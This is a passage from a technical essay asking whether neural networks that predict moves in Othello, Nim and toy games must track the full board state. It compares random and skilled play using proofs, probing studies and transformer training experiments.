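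Information that matters only for legality is much less useful for predicting skilled play. Suppose a predictor distinguishes position 5 from positions 1 to 4 but treats those four as one group, so it can't account for "left" being illegal at position 1. This adds 0.08 bits per token to its loss under random play, but only about 0.000008 bits with the expert who slips. The expert is at position 1 only about once in 12,000 moves, and would avoid "left" there even if it were legal.

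### Whether an optimal player can discard the board

The most radical version of the view appeared in the comments under Nanda's post. A reader proposed training a network on legal moves first, so that it would learn the board, then freezing those weights and training additional layers to play well. The reader asked whether the finished network would then have to include the board. An initial reply was that the network might not use the board if rules that took less computation worked as well.

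The writer Gwern Branwen went further and expected the proposal "to not work in the limit". Branwen argued that in a game like Othello, which has no chance or hidden information, all networks trained to win must converge on the same optimal solution, become value equivalent and ignore anything on the board that is irrelevant to reward. As an example, Branwen described a version of Othello in which the player can press a "win" button on the first turn. The optimal agent learns only to press the button, however rich the rest of the game is.

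The example is valid, and it also applies to prediction. Skilled players of that game would all press the button on their first move, so every record would be the same single token, and a predictor could be perfect without representing the board. This proves that at least one possible game can be played skillfully without a full model of it. Ordinary Othello has no such button, so the example doesn't settle how much of the board skilled players can ignore there.

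Branwen's other example was the endgame table, a database that lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces. Branwen noted that these tables play perfectly yet contain no world model and no chess concepts that a person could recognise. This example is weaker for the present question because, although the table doesn't model how moves change the board, it takes the whole board as its input. A network that is given only a list of moves would have to work out the position, or at least the part that the answer depends on, before it could look anything up.

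Alex Turner, who wrote the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, replied that Branwen's claim was strong and asked for results showing that trained agents converge in this way. Turner also asked why it wouldn't matter that real training stops early. Turner pointed out that even a single optimal policy can correspond to many different settings of a network's weights, some using a world model and others using heuristics, so the policy that training approaches doesn't determine what the network represents. Turner thought it more useful to ask which internal mechanisms training favours, given the network it starts from.

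Branwen conceded part of this point, saying that outside simple problems such as Othello, most agents will not converge fully and will keep traces of the world models they began with. A large language model connected to a robot would probably never lose most of its knowledge, but a small, fast network distilled from it for one task might lose much more. Branwen also said the loss is easy to prevent, for instance by rewarding the network for reconstructing the state. Turner answered that developers normally stop training large language models well before convergence, because going further is a poor use of computing power.

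Turner's argument is more convincing for trained networks. Branwen's claim concerns what an optimal agent could do without, so it is little help in judging whether training would remove a representation of the board that a network already has. Removing it takes some pressure, such as a shortage of capacity, and a network with capacity to spare can keep useless information without increasing its loss.

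Branwen's agents also differ from next-move predictors. An agent that maximises reward can settle on one good move in each position and discard information about the alternatives. A predictor of human games has to match how often people choose each move, including their mistakes, so it can discard only information that affects none of those frequencies.

Branwen thought Othello was already a real case, since the network that was better at the game had apparently discarded much of its world model. The claim rests on Nanda's remark about the network that learned from good play. But Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained that network from scratch to predict the moves of championship games. They never rewarded it for winning, and it had no earlier model of the board to discard. They also trained it on far fewer games than the network that learned from random play, which could explain a poorer model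 of the board even if predicting skilled games required just as much of the state.

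## The case that skilled play needs as much of the state, or more

Suppose a skilled player has at least a small chance of playing any legal move, however bad. The moves with positive probability are then exactly the legal ones, so the player's next-move distribution determines the set of legal moves. The argument from distinguishing continuations therefore applies as it does to random play, and an exact predictor of this player must distinguish every pair of states that an exact predictor of random play must distinguish.

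Predicting skilled play usually requires distinguishing more positions than predicting random play, because a skilled player can prefer different moves in positions where the rules allow the same ones. The predictor may even need facts outside the state, such as the player's strength. Suppose half of all players find the best move 90 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent. If an unknown player has just made the best move, the probability that their next move will also be the best is 78 per cent. After a mistake it is 66 per cent, even if both games have reached the same position. Estimating a player's strength doesn't help predict random play, but researchers have found such estimates inside chess networks trained on human games.

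The claim is that predicting random play requires the state and predicting skilled play does not. So for exact prediction, it can hold only if skilled players never make certain legal moves. A program that always picks the move it rates highest meets this condition. People probably don't, since even a blunder that a champion makes once in a million games has a positive probability. For such players, the claim has to be about approximate prediction, or about what a network learns from a limited number of games.

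The proof establishes how many distinctions a predictor must make, regardless of how often each one comes up. For example, an exact predictor of the walker who makes the preferred move nine times in ten must tell all five positions on the line apart, as under random play. But this walker spends 97 per cent of the time at positions 4 and 5, so the best prediction requires an average of only 1.17 bits of memory, compared with 2.30 for random play.

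A common model of imperfect skill makes the probability of a move rise exponentially with its value:

p(m) = e^(βQ(m)) / Σ e^(βQ(m′)).

Here Q(m) is the value of move m assuming best play afterwards, the sum runs over all legal moves m′, and β measures how strongly the player favours better moves. At β = 0, the player chooses among legal moves at random. As β grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best move. The proof still applies at any finite β, because every legal move keeps a positive probability.

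On the line, suppose the walker earns a point on each arrival at position 5, points lose a tenth of their value for each step of delay, and β is 3. The probability of moving right is then 73 per cent at position 2, 76 per cent at position 3 and 80 per cent at position 4. It rises because a wasted step loses more value when the next point is close. Under random play, these three positions have the same next-move distribution.

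### An expert at Nim

Predicting a player's next move can require the whole state even if the player never makes most of the legal moves. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins.

Charles Bouton published the solution in 1901. It uses the nim-sum, which is the sum of the pile sizes in binary, added column by column without carrying. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can always win. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, so their nim-sum is 010. The only move that brings it to zero takes two from the pile of 3. If the third pile holds 6 (110), the nim-sum is 001, and the only winning move takes one from the pile of 3. The table keeps the piles of 3 and 4 and varies the third pile.

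| Third pile | Only winning move | Number of legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one from the pile of 4 | 7 |
| 1 | two from the pile of 4 | 8 |
| 2 | three from the pile of 4 | 9 |
| 3 | the whole pile of 4 | 10 |
| 4 | the whole pile of 3 | 11 |
| 5 | two from the pile of 3 | 12 |
| 6 | one from the pile of 3 | 13 |
| 7 | none | 14 |

When there is a winning move, the expert never takes from the third pile, but the winning move is different for each size of that pile. Under random play, changing the third pile from 5 to 6 only increases the number of equally likely moves from 12 to 13.

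The legal moves in Nim reveal the size of every pile, so an exact predictor of random play needs the whole position too. But a mistake about the position can increase the expected loss much more under skilled play. Under random play, mistaking piles of 3, 4 and 5 for piles of 3, 4 and 6 adds 0.12 bits. If an expert plays the winning move with probability 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other legal moves, the same mistake adds 6.0 bits. As the recapture in chess suggested, some errors about legality add little loss under skilled play, but here the size of the misjudged pile determines which move is good.

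The winning move can depend on any number of piles. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, considers positions with one pile of two objects and many other piles that each hold one object or none. The expert's only winning move is to take both objects from the pile of two if the number of one-object piles is even, and one object from it if that number is odd.

Suppose a predictor's input shows 49 single objects but not whether there is a fiftieth, which is equally likely either way. It then can't predict which of the two moves a perfect expert will make any better than chance, and loses a full bit. A predictor of random play with the same information missing loses only about 0.01 bits. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, make the general point that hiding a small part of a Nim position can leave the visible part uncorrelated with the position's true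 value.

But a predictor that reads a list of moves can use a shortcut. Riis proves that if the opponent has just moved from a position with a nim-sum of zero, the expert can reply without adding up all the piles. The expert can compare the changed pile before and after the opponent's move, then make a move that changes the nim-sum in the same way. For example, if the piles are 3, 5 and 6 and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4, the nim-sum changes by 1. Reducing the 3 to 2 also changes it by 1 and restores zero, and the expert can find this reply without looking at the pile of 6.

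Riis tested this on boards of 20 piles with a million examples of such replies. A network that saw both the current and previous positions learned to restore a nim-sum of zero, but one that saw only the current position rarely did so. An expert who is already winning can therefore be much easier to predict from the record of the game than from the position alone. The shortcut still requires the sizes of the piles involved. It works only if the nim-sum was zero before the opponent's move, so it doesn't help with the expert's first winning move or with a reply to an opponent's mistake.

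### Which squares a prediction depends on

Li and colleagues looked for a similar dependence on distant parts of the board in Othello. They compared two networks they had trained, one on random games and the other on championship games. For a given position, they took each network's most likely move. Then, for each square in turn, they altered the network's activations so that a probe read a different disc there, and recorded how much the probability of that move fell. They call the resulting picture of the board a latent saliency map.

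In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, those squares usually had a large effect too, but so did many others. Li and colleagues' explanation is that expert moves depend on complex features of the whole board.

The maps support the view that skilled play needs more of the state, but less strongly than it may seem, because each map covers only one move. If play is random and a distant square makes an eleventh move legal, the probability of each of the other ten falls only from 10 to 9.1 per cent, so the square barely shows up on their maps. A predictor still needs that square to give the eleventh move its probability. Predicting random play can therefore depend on as many squares as predicting championship play when all the moves in a position are counted, even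 if each map shows only a few.

The method also misses some of the discs that a move flips. If a move flips several discs in a row, the map picks out only the first, because the move stays legal when one of the others changes colour. If a move flips discs in two directions, changing a disc in one direction also leaves it legal. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Probe errors may also have affected the maps. At the best layer, the probes misread 9.4 per cent of squares in the championship network, compared with 1.7 per cent in the other. The alterations may therefore have been less precise in the championship network, which could explain some of the extra squares on its maps.

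### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument. It proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. Here, a predictive model means the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′.

The theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other. The agent sees the full state. Someone gives it a goal, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, a sequence of such goals, or a choice between sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe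 the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate of each transition probability P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 1/2 and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the bound rises to 0.10, but it falls to 0.01 if the agent maintains that ratio for goals of up to 10,001 steps.

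The proof estimates how often action a leads from state s to s′ by having the agent choose between two goals, each of which begins with a different first action. One goal is to try a in s 20 times and land in s′ at most k times. The other is to land there more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. If the true probability is 0.35, an optimal agent prefers "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35.

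Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for short-sighted agents. If every goal must be achieved immediately after the first action, an agent can be optimal for all of them even though one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. This exception doesn't carry over to next-move predictors, although training scores them on one move at a time, because the agent in the theorem is given the current state and a next-move predictor has to work it out from the moves. Being exactly right after every history already requires the predictor to distinguish states that differ only in what becomes legal much later.

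Still, the theorem does not carry over to predicting a skilled Othello or Nim player. Discs never leave an Othello board and Nim piles never grow, so players cannot return to earlier positions within a game. One could treat a long series of games as a single process, with the board reset after each game, but the proof would then require players who can pursue goals such as reaching a certain position a given number of times. Real players only try to win. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining the transition probabilities requires the agent's optimal behaviour for several goals.

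Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the optimal policy for a single goal reveals about the environment. Their environment has n states and m actions, and an observer initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. An agent that picks one action for each state has mⁿ possible policies. For any non-constant reward that depends on the state, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

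In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used to test their method, the policy contains about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy contains very little information about most of them. Harwood and colleagues assume a perfect player with no memory and no randomness, and leave imperfect players to future work. Their result makes it unlikely that a single goal requires a full model of the environment, but it suggests that skilled behaviour always reflects some facts about it.

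*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they cannot fully see. This brings it closer to next-move prediction, where only the moves are visible, but the goals must still refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The cross-entropy loss depends only on observed moves, so the extended theorem does not apply to it either.

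Also, these theorems are about how actions change the world, whereas a predictor of skilled play needs to know the current position. An expert's choices could reveal little about the rules and still depend on every square of the board. The case that a predictor of skilled play needs the state therefore rests on the proof about players who may play any legal move, and on examples such as Nim.

### Needing information and learning it

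Defenders of the original claim can accept that proof and reply that a network trained on finite data need not learn everything that exact prediction requires. On the line with β = 3, using position 3's probabilities at positions 2 and 4 increases a predictor's next-move loss at those two positions by only about 0.005 bits. With so little to gain, the network may never learn to distinguish them from position 3.

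Results from the Othello networks fit this reply. The predictions of the network trained on championship games seem to depend on more squares than those of the network trained on random games, yet its top-rated move is illegal more often, 5.17 per cent of the time compared with 0.01 per cent. The amount of training data could also explain this gap, since the championship network was trained on about 110,000 games and the other on 20 million.

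Nim gives the defenders a better argument, because knowing only part of the position can be useless for predicting expert play. In Riis's positions, each of 50 piles holds one object or none with equal probability. A predictor of random play gains a little from each pile it learns to track, since it can stop predicting moves from that pile when it is empty. A predictor of the perfect expert that looks only at the position gains nothing from the first 49 piles and a full bit from the last. Training that improves a network in small steps therefore has no gain to build on until the network tracks every pile.

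Zhou and Riis found that this kind of problem is hard in practice. They trained a program in the style of AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, and it played Nim well only with fewer than ten piles. On larger boards, its network did no better than random guessing at choosing moves or judging who was winning. Discovering good play this way is harder than copying an expert, but Riis's network given only the current position also failed, even with a million correct replies to learn from.

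Skilled games may also leave out the positions that would require the most information. Zhou and Riis describe a board with one pile of two objects and 100 piles of one. The first player wins by taking the whole pile of two, and every later move removes a single object. A network could predict that winning move in every skilled game on this board by memorising it, without learning the rule about odd and even numbers that other positions on the board require.

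Chess and Othello are less extreme. Zhou and Riis point out that in games like chess and Go, part of the board usually still gives some information about who is winning. A network learning to predict skilled play in such games can therefore improve its predictions by tracking part of the position, and improve them further as it tracks the rest.

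## The case that next-move prediction of either kind needs only part of the state

The argument from distinguishing continuations applies to predictors that keep a summary of the game and update it with each new move, as recurrent networks do. After each token, a recurrent network computes a new fixed-size vector from the old vector and the token, so it cannot recover information the vector has lost. If it predicts exactly, its vector must determine the causal state, even when the differences between states affect predictions only much later.

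A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and its attention mechanism can copy information from all the earlier ones, so a detail missing from the newest vector can be recovered when a later prediction needs it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that this removes any inherent pressure to compress the past into a summary. On this view, neither kind of predictor has to hold the whole state at any one time, because predicting random play requires only the set of legal moves at each step, and predicting skilled play requires only the players' current preferences.

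### Exact prediction without a full summary

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *The Belief State Transformer*. They call a vector a "belief state" if it is enough to generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. Their Theorem 3 shows that a next-token predictor can be exact while predicting from a vector that is not a belief state.

The proof is an example with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB.

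| Tokens so far | Vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, −1) | A or B, 1/2 each |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| A, C | (1, −1) | A |
| B, C | (1, 1) | B |

This predictor loses 1 bit on the first token and nothing afterwards, which is the best possible result. Yet its vector is the same after A as after B, so that vector cannot determine how the sequence ends. The predictor gets the last letter right by rereading the first one. A recurrent network with the same vector after A and B could not reread the first letter, so it would have to guess the last one and would lose another bit.

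Predicting several tokens ahead does not necessarily solve the problem. In another example from Hu and colleagues, the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA are equally likely. After either D or S, the second letter is A or B with equal probability, and so is the third. A predictor that forecasts the two letters separately can therefore use the same vector for D and S, even though the letters match only after D.

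Theorem 3 concerns only the last vector, from which the network computes its prediction. A transformer could determine whether the walker on the five-position line is at an end by counting the "right" and "left" tokens at every step. The last vector needs to encode only the group (left end, middle or right end), but the count also gives the exact position. In Othello, the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, which depend on which discs earlier moves flipped. A transformer that outputs only the legal moves may still have to compute much of the board in its earlier layers.

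### Distinctions that trained transformers keep

Shai and colleagues found that a transformer trained on a simple source of bits represented differences that had no effect on the next bit. They hypothesize that exact prediction requires everything relevant to the future to be present at each step, somewhere across the layers, but they acknowledge that the theory is less clear for transformers than for recurrent networks. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) treats this hypothesis as something Shai and colleagues showed.

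The experiment by Shai and colleagues doesn't conflict with Theorem 3. No single layer, including the final one, represented the belief states well, and the full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers. The last vector could therefore lack distinctions that the network kept in other layers.

But the hypothesis is false as a strict requirement, as a longer version of Hu and colleagues' example shows. In this version, the sequences ACCA and BCCB are equally likely. After the second token, a transformer only has to predict C, which it can do without attending to the first letter, so its activations at that step can be identical in every layer for the two sequences. After the third token, it attends to the first letter and predicts the last one perfectly. The results of Shai and colleagues are therefore evidence about what training tends to produce, not about what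 exact prediction requires.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found a similar tendency in six general-purpose language models. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Where the belief state contained more information than the next-letter probabilities, the activations did too. Replacing the part of the activations that encoded the belief state with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse.

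On four representative sources, one of the models predicted about as well as a predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about recent letters could achieve this accuracy without a belief state. Their probes and interventions are better evidence that the models track a belief state, but these sources have only a few hidden states, far fewer than a board game. Shai and colleagues note that for any realistic game, the full set of belief states would need more dimensions than the network has, so a network that represents them must compress them.

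### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues test which distinctions a network relies on when it learns something new. They call the test an inductive bias probe, because inductive bias is the way a learner generalises from limited data. Unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't read activations.

In a test on Othello, researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on 100 labelled histories, record its guesses for other histories, and repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises according to the board, it should always make the same guess for two histories that lead to the same board. For histories that lead to different boards, its guesses should agree only about half the time.

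The score for respecting state measures the first property, and the score for distinguishing state measures the second. A perfect score on either is 1. A network that always guesses 1 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish any states, while one that guesses at random does the reverse, so neither score means much alone.

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next token, both on the line of five positions and on Othello. Two recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer designs (Mamba and Mamba-2) carry a fixed-size summary from step to step. The fifth type is a transformer.

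| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |

On the line, the transformer has the lowest score on both measures, as expected if rereading removes the pressure to keep a summary. In Othello, by contrast, the transformer respects state better than the other networks, but it distinguishes states less well than all of them except the LSTM.

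The transformer's top prediction was a legal Othello move 99.9 per cent of the time. A transformer that had never learned to predict moves scored 0.708 for respecting state and 0.843 for distinguishing it. Learning to predict the next move barely changed the first score but made the second much worse, as if the network had learned to treat some different boards as the same.

These scores come from a test that covers only a small family of early Othello boards, because its histories came from 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders. The scores also depend on how many labelled examples the network gets. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for distinguishing state rises to 0.853, while its score for respecting state falls to 0.578.

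Another of their experiments suggests that next-move training teaches a network a lot about the board. They trained transformers to report which colour has more discs. The answer depends on every disc, including those that don't affect the next move. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch. The pretrained transformer may rarely use the full board to generalise from 100 arbitrary labels, but it can learn to use much more of the board when a task requires it.

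### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If a network merges some boards, it might merge those with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues first looked for signs of this by training Mamba networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but even those with errors frequently had the same legal moves as the true board.

This is suggestive, but random errors would sometimes leave the legal moves unchanged too. Vafa and colleagues ran a more direct test using the next-token partition. They split pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones, then calculated the score for distinguishing state for each group. A network that generalised only by legal moves would score 0 on the first group and 1 on the second.

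The Othello transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different ones. Mamba scored 0.485 and 0.729. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the line, and Vafa and colleagues report that every difference was statistically significant.

The networks therefore tend to group boards by the next-token partition, but 0.458 is far from 0, so they still distinguish many boards that have the same legal moves. Overall resemblance between boards may also explain some of the gap. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than other boards do, so a network that generalised by resemblance would also confuse them more often.

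### Three routes by which training shapes a feature

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation for this partial merging. They study how training leads a transformer to represent a feature, such as the colour of a disc, at a particular step of the game. Each training update comes from the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. Rofin and colleagues split this gradient into three parts that add up exactly to the whole:

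- The direct part comes from the loss on the next move and passes through the activations at that step.
- The pre-cached part passes through the same activations but comes from the loss on later moves, because later steps can look back at them.
- The shared part does not pass through those activations. It still affects them because the transformer uses the same weights at every step.

In the example of ACCA and BCCB, the transformer doesn't need the first letter at the second step, but it must fetch that letter at the third. Because the same weights operate at both steps, it may fetch the letter at the second step too.

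In Othello, a disc's colour can have no effect on the current legal moves but affect later ones. Suppose Black is to move, A3 and E3 are empty, B3 and C3 are white, and D3 is black. Black can play A3, enclosing B3 and C3. If C3 were black, A3 would still be legal because it would enclose B3. As long as C3 doesn't matter along any other line, its colour has no effect on Black's legal moves. But if White later turns D3 white, this row makes A3 legal for Black only if C3 is black.

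Rofin and colleagues call a disc useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. They trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random games and fitted linear probes for disc colours. They then repeated the training run exactly and measured how far each part of every update moved the activations towards the final representation. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the totals, where a positive number means a part helped to form the representation.

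| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless discs, there is no detectable direct signal, since the direct interval includes zero. The other two parts are positive, and the shared part is the larger. The network still learns these discs, but the probes decode them less accurately than useful discs at every layer, and the gap grows in deeper layers. This fits both the tendency towards the next-token partition and the networks' ability to distinguish many boards with the same legal moves.

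Rofin and colleagues trained only one network and measured these effects only for the 16 central squares, at every fourth move. Their useless discs also include some that will keep their colour and never affect another move, because every row, column and diagonal through them is full. Such discs aren't part of the state as defined here, so part of the gap between useful and useless discs may come from information that no legal-move predictor needs.

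Rofin and colleagues also trained a network with the pre-cached part blocked, so that predicting later moves didn't train it to prepare information in advance. This network's training was much less stable, and it performed worse than the ordinary network and represented the board far less well. In theory, a transformer can reprocess the whole transcript at each step, but with only six layers it seems to rely on computation from earlier steps. This restores some of the pressure to keep information for later moves, even though exact prediction doesn't strictly require it.

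### Local rules in Othello networks

Studies of individual neurons in Othello-GPT suggest that it computes the legal moves from many small rules. Singh and colleagues cite one such rule from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is only approximate, because D4 cannot become "theirs" if it is empty. Other parts of the network would then have to correct the result.

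To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing these neurons with their trees barely affected the network's accuracy, but removing them reduced it sharply.

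Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons linked to one way of making a square legal, such as along a certain diagonal. Outside the middle 4×4 squares, this cut the square's probability to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76 per cent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons are therefore specific to their patterns, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of detecting that it is legal.

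The evidence of heuristics that Vafa and colleagues cite only partly supports their view that Othello networks don't rely on the full state. The rules in layers 5 and 6 depend on the colours of discs, which the earlier layers have to compute. A network can represent most of the board and still use that information through many separate rules, each involving a few squares.

These rules help explain how a network could predict well without an exact model of the game. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the average probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves is low for most of the game but rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. Rules that usually work but fail on crowded boards could produce this pattern, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

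### Training a transformer to keep a full summary

Hu and colleagues' Belief State Transformer adds a training objective to obtain a belief state, which suggests that next-token training alone does not guarantee one. The model reads the beginning of a sequence forwards and the end backwards, then predicts both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. In the example of ACA and BCB, it must be able to predict the last letter directly from the first, so it cannot use the same vector for A and B.

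Hu and colleagues prove that if both predictions are always exact, the vector for the beginning is a belief state. They show that the vector can be used to generate the future in reverse. It gives the probabilities of the last token, then of the token before it given the last one, and so on back to the present.

Next-latent prediction, the method of Teoh and colleagues, instead adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next vector from its current vector and the next token. If the vectors after A and B were the same, this network would predict the same next vector after C in both cases. But the vectors after AC and BC must differ, because the two sequences lead to different predictions. The extra objective therefore forces the transformer to give A and B different vectors from the start, much as the limits of a recurrent network would. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both objectives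 are met perfectly, every vector is a belief state.

Teoh and colleagues tested next-latent prediction on 91 million random routes through Manhattan. On routes like those in training, the top choice of both an ordinary transformer and one trained with next-latent prediction was always a legal turn. When the researchers replaced 75 per cent of the networks' choices with random legal detours, the ordinary transformer completed 85 per cent of its routes legally, and the one trained with next-latent prediction completed 95 per cent. Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, led to identical continuations in 65 per cent of cases for the ordinary transformer and 71 per cent with next-latent prediction.

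The extra objective may not be the only reason for the improvement. A transformer trained to predict several tokens ahead also completed 95 per cent of the routes with detours, although this kind of training doesn't guarantee belief states. Still, the ordinary transformer scored perfectly on the next-turn test and far from perfectly on the others. Even with random routes, it learned to predict next moves accurately without learning to treat the map consistently.

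### Direct rewards under random and skilled play

This weakens the claim that random legal play forces a network to track the state. Training a transformer on random play directly rewards predicting which moves are legal. It rewards tracking the rest of the state only indirectly, when information from one step helps at later steps or when weights learned for one position also operate in another. These indirect rewards can produce a fairly complete representation of the board, but they don't guarantee one.

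Predicting skilled play directly rewards knowing different parts of the state than predicting random play does. In the row from A3 to E3, the colour of C3 doesn't affect whether Black can play A3, so a predictor of random play gets no direct reward for knowing it. But A3 flips two discs if C3 is white and only one if it is black. A skilled player may like the move better in one case than the other, so a predictor of that player has a direct reason to track C3. When a disc decides only whether a terrible move is legal, knowing its colour directly helps a predictor of random play but hardly helps a predictor of skilled play.

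The indirect routes also exist under skilled play, because they come from the transformer's design. Their strength could differ, because a disc's colour has to matter in some training positions before the network can learn to track it in others. Rofin and colleagues trained their Othello network only on random games, so their measurements can't show whether skilled games would give a stronger or weaker indirect signal.

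## What records of play can and cannot reveal about the hidden state

A network's design and training affect what it learns, but the game records also limit what it can learn. With unlimited records of one kind of game and unlimited time to study them, a learner without a rulebook could work out the exact probability of every sequence of moves, but nothing more. If two different games would produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, no learner could tell from the records which one it was studying, so the differences between them are not identifiable.

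At best, a learner can distinguish states that differ in the probability of some future move. Grouping together states that give all future moves the same probabilities yields the causal states described by Shalizi and Crutchfield. A learner can draw finer distinctions without predicting any worse, but it cannot check from the games whether those distinctions are real.

Inferring the hidden state from records of play has limits similar to those of inferring a hidden Markov model from its output. In such a model, an unseen state changes at random, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, under certain conditions, the probabilities of three consecutive symbols determine the whole model except for the names of the hidden states. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability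 via Tensors* (2013) points out that a model with more hidden states can generate the same symbols. Othello has both ambiguities, because the colours of some discs are surplus detail and "black" and "white" are interchangeable names.

### Discs that no longer affect the moves

Once an Othello disc's row, column and both diagonals are full, players can't place a new disc on any line through it, so no later move can flip it or use it to enclose other discs. In random play, its colour therefore has no effect on later moves.

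No disc can become invisible before the twentieth move, because every square on the lines through it must first be filled. Those lines cover 22 squares for a disc on the edge of the board and 28 for a central disc. At most two of the four starting discs lie on the lines of any edge disc, so players must fill at least 20 of those squares. When the board is full, every disc is invisible.

A variant of Othello could have discs turn grey as soon as all their lines are full. It would allow exactly the same sequences of moves as the ordinary game, and random play would give them the same probabilities. A learner therefore could not tell which game it was studying, even from unlimited records of random games.

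An invisible disc still counts towards the final score, so it can matter to a skilled player. Suppose Black has two moves near the end of a game. The safe move draws 32–32. The risky move wins 36–28 if White makes a mistake, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and loses 28–36 otherwise. If a draw is worth half a win, Black should play safe, because the safe move is worth 0.5 wins and the risky move is worth 0.3 on average. Now suppose one invisible disc is white instead of black. The safe move loses 31–33, but the risky move still wins 35–29 if White makes the mistake, so Black should take the risk. To predict this player's moves exactly, a model needs to know the disc's colour, which it could ignore if the play were random.

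This depends on the player's goal. A player who maximizes the average final margin would choose the same move in both cases, because the white disc reduces Black's margin by two points whichever move Black plays.

Random games also contain no information about the object of the game. In reversed Othello, the player with fewer discs wins. Random play is the same as in ordinary Othello, but skilled players of the reversed game would avoid many of the moves that skilled players of the ordinary game seek out. Records of skilled play can therefore reveal which object the players were pursuing.

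### Mine and theirs

The legal moves in Othello depend on which discs belong to the player to move and which belong to the opponent, not on the colours themselves. After Black opens with C4, Black has discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5, White has one on E5, and White can play C3, E3 or C5. If we swap the colours and make it Black's turn, the legal moves are still C3, E3 and C5. If the same move is played in both positions, the resulting boards are still colour-swapped copies of each other. The two positions therefore have the same possible sequences of moves, with the same probabilities under random play. The probabilities also match under skilled play if the players treat the two colours alike, since the scoring does too.

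Few other symmetries preserve the names of moves. A mirrored Othello board has equivalent moves with different names, so a predictor must tell the two boards apart. Swapping colours in chess also changes the names, because the two sides' pawns move in opposite directions. White's e2e4, for example, corresponds to Black's e7e5.

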